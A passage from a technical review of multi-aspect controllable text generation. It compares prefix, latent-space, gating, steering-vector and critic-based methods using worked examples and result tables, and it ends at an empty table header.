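*A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) explains this weakening by the shape of the data. It treats an attribute as a distribution of sentences in a latent space, and a separately trained prefix or classifier as an estimate of that distribution's centre. Combining two prefixes or classifiers then means picking a point between two centres. This works for symmetric distributions, but skewed ones may overlap only in their tails, and the chosen point may miss that overlap.

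In a simple example, 100 positive sentences and 100 business sentences are points on a plane. Ninety of the positive sentences are at (0, 0), and ninety of the business sentences are at (6, 0). The other ten of each kind are at (3, 4), where the two attributes overlap. The centre of the positive sentences is then (0.3, 0.4), and the centre of the business sentences is (5.7, 0.4). The average of the two centres is (3, 0.4), and no sentence of either kind is within three units of it.

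Real sentence vectors show some of this. When Gu and colleagues projected the vectors for world news sentences onto two dimensions, the densest part lay near one end, with a long sparse tail and a separate cluster in a corner. The vectors for positive and negative reviews looked roughly symmetric, although a projection can hide a skew in the other dimensions.

The proposed remedy, intersection search, is the method called Discrete, which supplied PriorControl's encoder and prefix network. The encoder has to reconstruct sentences, keep the attributes of one aspect apart, and bring the centres of different aspects together. Without the last requirement, film reviews and news reports would sit far apart because they are different kinds of text. Dropping it lowered sentiment relevance from 86.7 to 71.6 per cent.

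The search begins with random points in the space and keeps the 1,000 that are closest, on average, to some sentence of every wanted attribute. For each of these candidates h, it finds the K nearest sentences with each attribute t, averages them to get mₜ, and moves the candidate to

h_new = Σ wₜ · mₜ / Σ wₜ

where the weights wₜ set the balance between the attributes. After at most 15 rounds, the method picks at random from the ten candidates closest to their neighbours and turns that point into a prefix.

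With K = 10 in the example, a candidate at (3, 3) jumps to (3, 4) in one step, because the ten nearest sentences of both kinds are there. A candidate at (3, 0.4) moves to (3, 0) and gets stuck there, so the choice of starting points matters. With K = 100, the search averages all the sentences and every candidate ends up at (3, 0.4).

The experiments showed the same effect. No attribute had more than 5,000 training sentences, so K = 5,000 reduces the search to the midpoint of the centres. Average relevance was 75.5 per cent at that setting, compared with 87.4 per cent at K = 200. Very small values also scored lower than K = 200, with 85.0 per cent at K = 3 and 78.8 per cent at K = 1, and their results were erratic because single odd sentences had too much influence.

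This is the best evidence for the explanation, since the encoder and the language model stayed the same and only the chosen point changed. But Gu and colleagues tuned the weights by hand for each combination, scoring generated text up to eight times per weight. For positive world news, they settled on 2 for sentiment, 12 for topic and 1 for non-toxicity. If they tuned only at K = 200, the setting they finally used, that would have favoured it in the comparison.

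### Meeting points in the prior space

PriorControl's flow maps each attribute to a Gaussian, which has no long tail on one side, so averaging the centres is less risky there. The simplest version of the method draws points around a weighted average of the centres. The optimised version looks for the point z that solves

maximise Σ αᵢ · log π(z | aᵢ) subject to π(z | aᵢ) = π(z | aⱼ) for every pair of attributes

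Here π is the Gaussian density of an attribute and αᵢ its weight.

Suppose "positive" is a Gaussian with centre 0 and width 1, and "business" is one with centre 6 and width 2. At the midpoint, 3, the density for business is about 15 times the density for positive. The two densities are equal at about 2.2, where the density for positive is more than seven times its value at the midpoint. The midpoint therefore favours the attribute with the wider distribution, and constraining the densities to be equal corrects this.

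PriorControl finds such a point with an equation like LatentOps's, which moves z towards higher densities. An extra term strongly counteracts the imbalance whenever one attribute's log density exceeds another's by more than a threshold.

The flow reshapes the distributions, but it can't make positive business news more common. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* reports that the regions where attributes combine also have low density in the prior space.

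### The test with 1,400 sentences

Gu and colleagues compared methods on all eight combinations of two sentiments and four news topics, always with non-toxicity as a third attribute. For each combination, each method generated five texts from each of 35 openings, for a total of 1,400 texts per method. PriorControl was later tested in the same way. The table shows relevance in per cent, averaged over the combinations.

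| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 76.1 | 73.8 | 94.2 | 81.4 | 116.6 |
| Contrastive prefixes, concatenated | 67.3 | 71.8 | 92.6 | 77.2 | 54.6 |
| LatentOps | 82.9 | 67.6 | 94.2 | 81.6 | 52.2 |
| Intersection search | 86.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 87.4 | 28.4 |
| PriorControl, averaged centres | 88.0 | 87.4 | 94.3 | 89.9 | 34.7 |
| PriorControl, optimised | 92.5 | 89.3 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 29.6 |

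The average scores make every method look better than it is. The openings were not chosen to provoke abuse, so non-toxicity was easy to achieve and raised all the averages. More importantly, the test scored each aspect separately and did not count how many texts had every attribute. Going by the separate scores, between 49.9 and 73.8 per cent of GeDi's texts had both the right sentiment and the right topic. The range is 71.5 to 84.8 per cent for intersection search and 81.8 to 89.3 per cent for optimised PriorControl.

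PriorControl and intersection search share a latent space, so comparing them provides another check on Gu and colleagues' explanation. Averaging the centres gave 75.5 per cent relevance in the latent space and 89.9 per cent in the prior space. Averaging apparently works much better once the distributions are no longer skewed. Optimisation added another 2.3 points but reduced distinctness from 55.5 to 51.6. Narrower sampling also increases relevance and reduces variety.

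Human annotators ranked the methods in the same order on sentiment and topic. They rated intersection search 3.47 out of 5 for sentiment and 3.39 for topic, compared with 2.96 and 2.72 for GeDi. They also rated GeDi more fluent than the contrastive prefixes (3.08 versus 2.26), although GeDi's perplexity was much higher.

GeDi's results for business news show the effect of rarity. Business reports are often negative, and GeDi produced the right topic in 75.7 per cent of texts both when it controlled topic alone and when it also had to make the news negative. When the news had to be positive, topic relevance fell to 54.3 per cent. Intersection search reached 91.7 per cent for positive business news but only 58.0 per cent for positive world news, so it doesn't solve the problem for every rare combination.

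Some of the high scores may overstate how well the methods control topic. One of intersection search's samples of negative science and technology news is a complaint about a film, whose only link to technology is a remark about the sound system. The topic classifier was trained on four kinds of news and had to assign every text to one of them. If it tends to label film reviews as science and technology, a method can score well by producing negative film reviews instead of technology news. That would help explain why intersection search scored 98.0 per cent on topic for this combination, and why science and technology needed much less weight than the other three topics.

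### How two prefixes disturb each other

Some of the loss must come from the controllers rather than from the rarity of the attribute combination. Negative business news is common, and GeDi handled it without loss, but contrastive prefixes fell from 88.4 to 56.0 per cent on negative sentiment and from 93.5 to 79.2 per cent on business.

The attention formula shows one way in which prefixes weaken each other. Let X be the attention weight of the text before normalisation, and let P₁ and P₂ be the weights of two prefixes. With both present, the output of an attention layer is

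z′ = (X · z + P₁ · u₁ + P₂ · u₂) / (X + P₁ + P₂)

where z is the original output and u₁ and u₂ are the contributions of the prefixes. Suppose each prefix has a 0.4 share of the attention when it is alone. Together, each gets 0.29, and the share of the text drops from 0.6 to 0.43. Both prefixes have lost more than a quarter of their influence, and the text has lost influence too. The next layer then receives activations that neither prefix met in training.

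Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, call this problem mutual interference and propose a way to measure it. They train two prefixes separately, each on data labelled for one aspect. They also train a pair jointly on data labelled for both, so that the two learn to work together. For a layer with output H, the interference is the distance between the two results:

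MI ≈ ‖H(x, separately trained pair) − H(x, jointly trained pair)‖

If the separate pair gives an activation of (4, 6) and the joint pair gives (1, 2), the interference is 5. This measure is only a proxy for lost control, because two joint training runs with different random starts would probably produce different activations, and the distance between them would count as interference even if both pairs worked perfectly.

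On restaurant reviews, Huang and colleagues found that the distance for prefixes accumulates over the 12 layers where the prefixes were inserted. The distance grew less for soft prompts, which enter only at the embedding layer.

They also derive a lower bound. If a₁ is the first prefix's share of attention when it is alone, b₁ its smaller share when both are present, and a₂ and b₂ the same for the second prefix, then within one attention head

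MI > (a₁ − b₁) · ‖u₁‖ + (a₂ − b₂) · ‖u₂‖

In the example, both differences are 0.11. The bound is nonzero whenever the prefixes have any effect, which would mean that separately trained prefixes always perform worse than jointly trained ones.

However, the proof assumes, without showing it, that a jointly trained pair changes the layer's output by more than the sizes of the changes that each separate prefix makes alone, added together. Simply adding the two changes can't produce this result. For example, changes of (3, 0) and (0, 4) have lengths of 3 and 4, which total 7, but their sum has a length of only 5. Huang and colleagues argue that interaction between the prefixes makes the joint change larger, which may be true in some layers and false in others. The bound is therefore better treated as a reason to suspect large prefixes than as a law.

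The bound also suggests reducing interference by shrinking u₁ and u₂. Halving them halves the bound, but it also halves the push towards the attributes, and setting them to zero removes the control entirely. Even then, a smaller lower bound does not guarantee less interference.

### Prompt Gating

The method that Huang and colleagues built on this analysis, Prompt Gating, lets training decide how strong each controller should be in each layer. It starts with a soft prompt for each aspect and a short description in words, such as "This is a positive review." After the attention step in every encoder layer, it adds a trained vector P to the activation A at each position of the soft prompt and multiplies the result by a gate:

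A′ = σ(G) ⊙ (A + P)

The sigmoid σ turns each number in the trained vector G into a gate between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. If A is 2, P is 1 and the gate is 0.25, the new value is (2 + 1) × 0.25 = 0.75. Each aspect changes only its own positions, so the added vectors don't interfere with one another inside the attention step the way prefixes do. The gates tended to be smaller where the added vectors were larger.

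Each controller trains on its own data, and users combine controllers by placing them side by side. In the test with two aspects, removing the sigmoid left the gates unbounded and lowered sentiment relevance from 84.8 to 76.5 per cent and topic relevance from 75.0 to 61.0 per cent. Moving the gates to the end of the layer, after the feed-forward step, lowered the two scores much more, to 56.7 and 32.5 per cent, so the position of the gates matters at least as much as their size.

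### The restaurant-review test

Huang and colleagues tested this on Yelp reviews with two sentiments and three cuisines: American, Mexican and Asian. For each combination of sentiment and cuisine, each method wrote 25 texts from each of 15 openings. The last column shows how much average relevance changed when the method had to control both aspects instead of one.

| Method | Sentiment (%) | Cuisine (%) | Average (%) | Change (points) |
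|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 99.5 | 51.4 | 75.4 | −22.9 |
| Intersection search | 77.5 | 67.0 | 72.2 | −16.1 |
| Soft prompts | 48.3 | 48.1 | 48.2 | −7.3 |
| Prefixes | 47.5 | 69.1 | 58.3 | −23.3 |
| Prompt Gating | 84.8 | 75.0 | 79.9 | −9.5 |

The test requested every attribute equally often, so texts generated without regard to the request would average 50 per cent for sentiment and 33.3 per cent for cuisine. Prefixes scored 84.8 per cent for sentiment alone but 47.5 per cent in combination, so they no longer controlled sentiment when attributes were combined.

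Soft prompts averaged 55.5 per cent when controlling one aspect, compared with 41.7 for texts generated without regard to the request. Adding the second aspect lowered their average by only 7.3 points, but that was about half of their small advantage. Prefixes lost nearly three fifths of a much larger advantage, and Prompt Gating lost a fifth of its own.

A translation test separates interference from rarity more clearly. Huang and colleagues controlled the tense and keywords of English translations from German, and took both from the correct translation of each sentence, so every requested combination existed. A prefix for keywords alone produced 85.3 per cent of the requested words, but only 7.5 per cent when a second prefix was present. The BLEU score fell from 36.7 to 0.4, so the output was no longer a translation. In this test, the share of keywords produced fell much less with soft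 prompts, from 74.9 to 64.6 per cent, and with Prompt Gating, from 89.9 to 85.3 per cent.

### Why the ranking changed

GeDi trailed intersection search by six points in the news test but led it by three in the restaurant test. The lead comes from averaging the sentiment and topic scores. A classifier found the right sentiment in 99.5 per cent of GeDi's texts, but topic relevance fell from 97.3 per cent when topic was controlled alone to 51.4 per cent when it was controlled together with sentiment. Most of the texts that stayed on topic were about American food. When the request was for a negative review of Mexican food, only 11.9 per cent of the texts were about Mexican food. At most 51.4 per cent of GeDi's texts can have had both attributes, compared with at most 67.0 per cent for intersection search.

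Human annotators disagreed sharply with the sentiment classifier. They rated GeDi's sentiment 1.67 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for intersection search and 4.44 for Prompt Gating. Huang and colleagues suggest that GeDi often produced disfluent sentences with mixed sentiment, which annotators marked down. Its perplexity of 617 supports this. As in the PPLM tests, the classifier had no label for text that was neither positive nor negative.

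Intersection search also scored lower than it had on news. The topics were now cuisines, the training set had 30,000 sentences per attribute, and the weights came from a search over preset values. Huang and colleagues found that the method was very sensitive to these weights and to how the attributes were distributed in the training data. For positive reviews of Asian food, it got the sentiment right in 36.3 per cent of texts and the cuisine in 43.7 per cent. Such reviews are not rare, so the search seems to have been badly placed rather than short of examples. The comparison with Prompt Gating is less even, because Huang and colleagues built Prompt Gating, their own method, on BART-large and kept the published settings for the other two methods.

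Adding tense as a third aspect and keywords as a fourth widened the gap between prefixes and Prompt Gating.

| Method | Aspects | Sentiment (%) | Cuisine (%) | Tense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 3 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 24.5 |
| Intersection search | 3 | 65.3 | 55.8 | 54.3 |
| Prompt Gating | 3 | 76.9 | 62.7 | 62.2 |
| Prefixes | 4 | 37.3 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| Prompt Gating | 4 | 75.3 | 62.5 | 60.1 |

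With four aspects, prefixes no longer controlled sentiment or cuisine. Prompt Gating produced 54.5 per cent of the requested keywords and lost at most about two points on each of the other three aspects. It had lost more when going from two aspects to three, with a drop of 12 points for cuisine. Adding tense took 6.3 hours of training for Prompt Gating and 30.1 for intersection search, which had to rebuild its whole latent space.

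### When steering vectors cancel or add up

Steering vectors don't compete for attention, but they can still get in each other's way. If a user adds several vectors vᵢ in the same layer with strengths αᵢ, the activation h becomes

h′ = h + Σ αᵢ · vᵢ

Take two vectors of length 1 and let the first be (1, 0). The table shows what happens for three choices of the second.

| Second vector | Cosine similarity | Sum | Movement along each vector | Length of the sum |
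|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.79 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. When two vectors of length 1 are added, the movement along each is 1 plus their cosine similarity. Opposed vectors therefore weaken each other, while similar ones produce too much movement. Vectors at right angles don't change the movement along each other, but the combined edit is 41 per cent longer than either one alone, which increases the risk of unnatural text.

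Even if two steering vectors are orthogonal (at right angles) in one layer, their effects may not stay separate in later layers. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined vectors for the output language with a vector for concise answers on four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion weights. They added each vector in the layer that suited it, such as layer 6 for language and layer 14 for conciseness on the smallest model. Both kinds of vector worked alone, and they were nearly orthogonal. Yet the pair's average score was generally lower than that of written instructions, and the results varied widely between languages.

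The paper's score is the harmonic mean of success in the target language, reduction in length and relevance to the question, so one weak result lowers it sharply. In an example that the paper counts as successful, someone asked how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is. The steered model answered with a line of faulty German about avoiding infection and did not mention herd immunity.

Kang and colleagues point to a slight positive similarity between the language and conciseness vectors in late layers. This can explain only part of the weakening, because they added the vectors in early and middle layers. The conciseness vector may also have had less effect because it was derived from English prompts but applied to a model already being steered toward another language.

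Steering strength has to be balanced as well as direction. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found that steering topic and sentiment with equal strength in diffusion language models pushes topic too far and sentiment not far enough.

### Gates and orthogonal vectors

If two vectors conflict, one solution is to avoid applying both to the same token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, do this with a gate for each attribute t:

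h′ = h + Σ Gₜ(h) · θₜ, where Gₜ(h) = σ(wₜ · h + bₜ)

Each gate is a small probe that reads the current activation and returns a number between 0 and 1, which scales the steering vector θₜ. With the opposed vectors from the table and gates of 0.9 and 0.1, the edit is (0.84, 0.08). It moves the activation 0.84 along the first vector, more than twice as far as adding both vectors at full strength would.

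The method, MAT-Steer, trains the vectors and gates to make the activations of unwanted answers resemble those of wanted ones. One penalty keeps the gates closed when the activation is already good, and another keeps most of them closed even when it is not. A third penalizes the sum of the squared cosine similarities between the vectors, which pushes them towards right angles. MAT-Steer also restores each edited activation to its original length, so adding more vectors can't make it longer.

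The gates worked as intended on a set of toxic and neutral sentences. For toxic sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the others 0.14. For neutral sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.08 and the others 0.12.

Nguyen and colleagues trained vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias together on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 49.9 to 61.9 per cent for truthfulness, from 48.1 to 57.6 for toxicity and from 51.8 to 60.3 for bias. The truthfulness score was 59.7 without the orthogonality penalty, 58.1 without the penalty that keeps most gates closed, and 57.4 without the one that protects good activations. So choosing where to apply a vector seems to matter somewhat more than the angle between vectors. But each question set measured only one attribute, so these results don't show that the vectors can improve all three in a single text.

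The gains were smaller when others repeated the method. *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAT-Steer raised the same measure of truthfulness from 45.6 to 49.7 per cent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The models and training settings differed, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

### Shared directions and the number of attributes

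Strict separation also has a drawback, because attributes may have something in common. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the controlled part of the activation into one shared group of directions and a private group for each attribute. They first form the shared group from the directions that account for at least 60 per cent of the variation among the attributes' average activations. Then, for each attribute in turn, they remove everything that lies in the groups already chosen and keep the strongest remaining directions as its private group. An attribute with more complex activations gets more directions.

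The edit is

h′ = h + Rᵀ · m(h) ⊙ (Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R gives the activation's current position along each chosen direction, and Wh + b gives the trained target for each position. The mask m(h) contains a number between 0 and 1 for each direction. If the position along a direction is 2, the target is 6 and the mask is 0.5, the edit moves the position to 4.

Dividing the directions into groups, including a shared one, raised average truthfulness scores from 39.6 to 42.5 compared with training all attributes in one undivided group. It also raised a safety score for refusing unsafe requests from 0.451 to 0.529, while the bias score stayed at 0.637. Reserving 20 to 40 per cent of the directions for the shared group worked best, and having no shared group gave worse results.

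Jiang and colleagues also trained controllers for one to ten attributes together, averaging each attribute's results over five random selections of the others. Performance was best with two or three attributes. The gains shrank from five attributes onwards, and with nine or ten, some attributes were no better than without steering, or even worse. Dominant attributes such as refusal and style took over the shared directions at the expense of weaker attributes. Since these controllers were trained jointly, joint training delays the decline but does not prevent it. Anyone who adds an attribute therefore has to test the existing ones again.

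## What happens when prefixes, activation edits and critics are combined?

Prefixes, activation edits and critics act at different points in the model, so one system can use all of them. A prefix could set the tone of a review, an activation edit could limit its toxicity and a critic could keep it on topic. But researchers usually train each controller on the unmodified base model. Adding a prefix changes the activations and the generated text, so a probe or critic trained without the prefix may score them incorrectly.

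### When a critic's values go out of date

A critic estimates the chance of success, V, which depends on the model that finishes the text. Another controller can therefore change V even when the text so far stays the same.

In the earlier example, the base model chose tokens A and B equally often. The finished text had the attribute with probability 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B, so V was 0.6 before the choice. Suppose a critic has learned these values exactly, and someone then adds a prefix. The prefix changes the probabilities of A and B to 0.2 and 0.8, and raises the probability of the attribute to 0.9 after either token. The choice of token no longer affects the attribute, so a correct critic would multiply both token probabilities by 0.9/0.9 = 1. The old critic would still multiply A's probability by 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 and B's by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

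| Token | Probability with the prefix | Old critic's weight | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The old critic raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.33, but the attribute is still 90 per cent likely, so the text changes for no benefit. With λ = 5, Controlled Decoding's exponential rule would distort the choice even more, raising the probability of A to 0.65.

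The products in the table add up to 0.8, but they would add up to 1 if the critic were accurate. When a critic scores the whole vocabulary, we can therefore check this sum at every token with almost no extra computation. A sum far from 1 shows that the critic's values don't fit the model, although a sum of 1 doesn't prove that they do.

An outdated critic can also make the target attribute less common. Under a prefix for sarcasm, "thrilling" might often begin a scathing review. Suppose A and B remain equally likely, but reviews are now positive half the time after A and 90 per cent of the time after B. Without the critic, 70 per cent of reviews are positive. Decoding with the old critic selects A two thirds of the time, which lowers the share to 63 per cent.

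A prefix does no harm if it multiplies every value by the same factor. If it raises the two values from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.96 and 0.48, A is still twice as promising as B, and rescaling gives the right probabilities. The error is also limited when the model changes only slightly. By Pinsker's inequality, if the new model's continuations diverge from the old model's by D nats, the value can change by at most √(D/2). For 0.02 nats the limit is 0.1. Above 2 nats the limit exceeds 1, so it no longer constrains the value.

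### When a probe reads shifted activations

Probes have a similar weakness. The toxicity probe from the LiSeCo example has weights (3, 4) and an upper limit of 5. The activation (1, 0) scores 3, so LiSeCo does not edit it. If a prefix for formal style adds (1, 0.5) to every activation in that layer without making the text more toxic, every score rises by 3 · 1 + 4 · 0.5 = 5. The harmless activation then scores 8, and LiSeCo edits it.

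A shift in the opposite direction would hide toxicity, because an activation that used to score 10 would score 5 and pass. LiSeCo still keeps the probe's score in range in both cases, but the score no longer reflects how toxic the text is.

A critic that reads activations instead of words can go wrong in two ways, because the prefix changes both the critic's input and the outcome the critic is supposed to predict.

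### Critics on models they were not trained for

Kim and colleagues tried CriticControl on a GPT-2 Medium that they had already fine-tuned for positive reviews with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. PPO changes the model's weights, so this is not a test of two controllers on a frozen model, but it raises the same question about the critic.

| Model | Positive texts | Grammar score | Perplexity |
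|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on film reviews | 0.57 | 0.78 | 11.91 |
| The same with CriticControl | 0.90 | 0.87 | 12.97 |
| After PPO | 0.94 | 0.84 | 13.43 |
| After PPO, with CriticControl | 0.99 | 0.80 | 13.44 |

The critic removed most of the remaining failures, and with about 2,500 texts per row, this is unlikely to be chance. But it lowered the PPO model's grammar score, although it had raised the other model's. Perplexity hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the drop. The cause is uncertain because Kim and colleagues do not report whether they retrained the critic for the PPO model. The same reward model guided both kinds of training, so the last five points may partly reflect that model's quirks.

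Mudgal and colleagues found that a critic trained on the original model also worked well on a version fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. When the critic chose each block of text from 8 candidates, the DPO model was about as helpful and harmless as the original model with 32 candidates, at a similar total divergence of about 5 nats.

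About half of that divergence came from the fine-tuning, which is too much for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything. A likelier explanation is that choosing the best block requires only ranking the blocks correctly, not estimating their values accurately. A block also contains more of the finished response than a single token does, so less depends on how the model continues. These results therefore don't show that an old critic can safely reweight individual tokens.

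Even a critic trained on the right model can still rank candidates wrongly. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on picking the most promising of several next steps in a mathematical solution. A standard critic picked the better of two steps 60 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for one that wrote out its reasoning first.

The same study tested whether a strong model can estimate the value of a partial text without information about the actor, the model that will finish it. Shan and colleagues gave GPT-5 partial solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base and had it estimate the smaller model's chance of reaching the right answer. They compared these estimates with the results of repeated continuations.

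| Critic | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, told little about the actor | 0.164 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, told the actor's size and average success | 0.129 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B critic, trained on the actor's results | 0.051 | 0.23 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. Describing the actor helped GPT-5 somewhat, but a much smaller critic did far better after training on the actor's results. Without the description, the small critic's error rose only to 0.058. The task was to predict which mistakes this particular actor would make, not to spot mathematical mistakes in general, at which GPT-5 may well have been better. Replacing an outdated critic with a stronger general model is therefore no substitute for training on the combined system's texts.

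### DisCup: training a soft prompt with a critic

Using the critic only in training is one way to avoid a mismatch during generation. *DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) trains a soft prompt of about ten vectors so that the language model produces the words a classifier prefers.

At each position in a training text, the frozen GPT-2 Large proposes its most likely next tokens, 70 of them in the main sentiment test. A classifier adds each candidate c to the text so far and estimates the probability d(c) that the result is positive. A softmax turns these estimates into target weights:

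s(c) = exp(d(c)/α) / Σ exp(d(c′)/α)

The sum runs over all the candidates c′, and a smaller α concentrates the weight on the best ones. If the only candidates are "thrilling" and "dull", with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, α = 0.5 gives them weights of 0.83 and 0.17. Training then adjusts the soft prompt to minimise

L = − Σ s(c) log p(c) − Σ s′(c) log(1 − p(c))

where p(c) is the model's probability for the candidate with the soft prompt in place. The weights s′ come from 1 − d(c), so "dull" has the larger weight in the second sum, and training lowers its probability.

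The base model's probabilities determine which tokens become candidates but do not affect their target weights, so this weighting does not follow Bayes' rule. Two candidates with the same classifier score get the same target weight even if one is a hundred times as likely under the base model. This may be why longer candidate lists improved control but raised perplexity.

The next table compares DisCup with an ordinary soft prompt and with a classifier that reweights every token during generation. The goal for all three was to generate positive text.

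| Method | Positive after neutral openings (%) | Positive after negative openings (%) | Perplexity | Texts with film words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft prompt | 78.1 | 40.9 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Classifier at every token | 96.9 | 56.0 | 228.8 | 1.8 |
| DisCup | 95.0 | 65.0 | 48.7 | 3.2 |

The last column shows DisCup's main advantage over ordinary training. The soft prompts were trained on film reviews, while the openings came from general web text. The ordinary prompt put film vocabulary into most of its outputs, whereas DisCup took its target words from the base model's suggestions and mostly learned the sentiment. The second sum in the loss had the largest effect on the negative openings, where it raised the share of positive texts from 49.9 to 65.0 per cent.

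DisCup took 0.94 seconds to generate 20 tokens, compared with 0.78 for GPT-2 Large alone and 2.54 for DExperts. Its average toxicity score was 0.064, close to the 0.062 achieved by running the classifier at every token, and its perplexity was much lower (40 versus 355). These tests used texts of only 20 tokens, and the classifier that judged sentiment was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the one used to train DisCup.

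DisCup runs no critic during generation, so no critic can conflict with the prompt. But the classifier used to train the prompt scores only the words so far, so DisCup loses a critic's ability to account for how the text will end. Changing the classifier's influence also requires retraining the prompt.

### RE-Control: editing activations with a value function

*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents RE-Control, which combines a critic with an activation edit. To train the critic, the base model responds to many prompts, and a reward model scores each finished response. The critic is a value function, a network of two or three layers that learns to predict this score from the base model's last activation at each token, using temporal-difference errors as CriticControl does.

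During generation, the method starts with an edit u of zero and repeats the update

u ← u + α · ∇V(h + u)

where h is the last activation and α the step size. After a fixed number of updates, the model turns h + u into next-token probabilities and samples a token. Like PPLM, this climbs a gradient at every token, but the gradient passes only through the small value function and not through the language model. Unlike a critic that reweights probabilities, it doesn't have to score each candidate separately.

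Kong and colleagues tested the method on conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour. GPT-4 compared 300 responses with replies that people had preferred. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4 rated better, and includes results with an added written instruction to be helpful and harmless.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 57.6 | 42.3 |
| Instruction | 66.0 | 52.3 |
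| Next-token critic | 74.6 | 49.6 |
| Next-token critic and instruction | 74.3 | 51.6 |
| RE-Control | 75.6 | 58.0 |
| RE-Control and instruction | 80.3 | 62.6 |

Adding the instruction to RE-Control improved the result by nearly five points on both models. With 300 responses, either gain could be due to chance, but seeing a similar gain on both models makes a real benefit more likely. The next-token critic gained little or nothing from the instruction, and on Falcon the combination did no better than the instruction alone. An outdated critic would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. RE-Control was also much faster than the next-token critic, taking 0.85 hours instead of 32 on Vicuna.

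RE-Control edits activations by following the gradient of a value function instead of pushing them in one fixed direction, but the value function has the same weaknesses as a probe. Its gradient can lead to activations that the base model never produces naturally, and it may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies a high reward, such as a friendly question.

Kong and colleagues therefore keep the edits small by limiting the step size and the number of updates. When they raised these settings too far, diversity and coherence fell almost to zero, and larger steps eventually lowered the reward too. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) reports a similar limit on Hermes3-8B, where average reward was highest at a step size of 0.5 and 100 updates.

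They also trained the value function to score preferred responses above rejected ones. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, this scored only 0.2 to 1.3 points higher than RE-Control across two models and two data sets. Fine-tuning with DPO beat both methods by at least 2 points in all four cases. Kong and colleagues, however, had found that RE-Control beat DPO on Vicuna. The two studies used different judges and reward models, so it is still unclear how the methods rank.

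### Learning from the steered model's own texts

Entesari and colleagues avoid an outdated value function by not training one. Their method writes several responses to the user's prompt with the current steering vectors, scores the finished responses and adjusts the vectors to make responses like the better ones more likely. It then repeats the process with the adjusted vectors, so the scores always reflect the model's current behaviour. Every new prompt therefore requires many complete responses, as many as choosing the best draft from a pool of the same size.

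One part of the method, the penalty for changing the output, uses an estimate made from the base model's texts before steering begins. Entesari and colleagues prove that the resulting error grows at most in proportion to the total length of the edits at earlier tokens, so the estimate stays usable when the edits are small. The bound also contains the square root of the vocabulary size, which makes it too loose for a user to work out how small the edits must be.

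### What to train first

Few studies have directly tested a learned prefix, an activation edit and a critic together on a current model. The studies above combine a critic with fine-tuning, or an edit with a written instruction. One direct test would be to train one critic on the base model and another on the same model with a prefix, then use each critic on the prefixed model and compare attribute relevance, divergence and text quality.

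Until such tests exist, the evidence supports training the controllers in the order in which they act. The prefix or soft prompt comes first, because it changes the activations that everything else depends on. The probe is then trained on activations recorded with the prefix in place, and the critic on texts generated with both the prefix and the probe active. With an accurate critic, decoding then samples exactly from the combined model's texts that have the attribute. If the prefix has raised the attribute's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the critic adds only 0.11 nats of divergence instead of 0.51, but it can't undo the prefix's other changes.

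The critic affects which texts the probe is later applied to, but not the activations the model computes for a given text, so the probe should need less correction than after a change of prefix. If the critic's estimates still don't match how the finished texts turn out, the critic needs more training on the combined system. Shan and colleagues follow the same principle by alternating updates to the critic and the language model.

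Changing the prefix later means retraining the probe and the critic, which can take a lot of data. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) notes that RE-Control's value function needed responses to 349,000 prompts from one data set. When retraining is impractical, it is safer to generate several complete drafts with the combined model and pick the best with a reward model, because the score of a finished text doesn't depend on which model produced it.

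## How do the methods compare on the same tests, and with plain prompting?

Most of the results so far come from separate experiments, each with its own base model, openings and classifiers. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* has the fullest common test of single attributes. It tested each method on two sentiments, four news topics and non-toxicity, one at a time. For each attribute, the method generated five texts of about 50 tokens from each of 35 openings, or 1,225 texts across the seven attributes. All the methods in the table used GPT-2 medium and about 10,000 training sentences per aspect. The first three columns give attribute relevance as percentages, and distinctness is again the average of Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3.

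| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity | Perplexity | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
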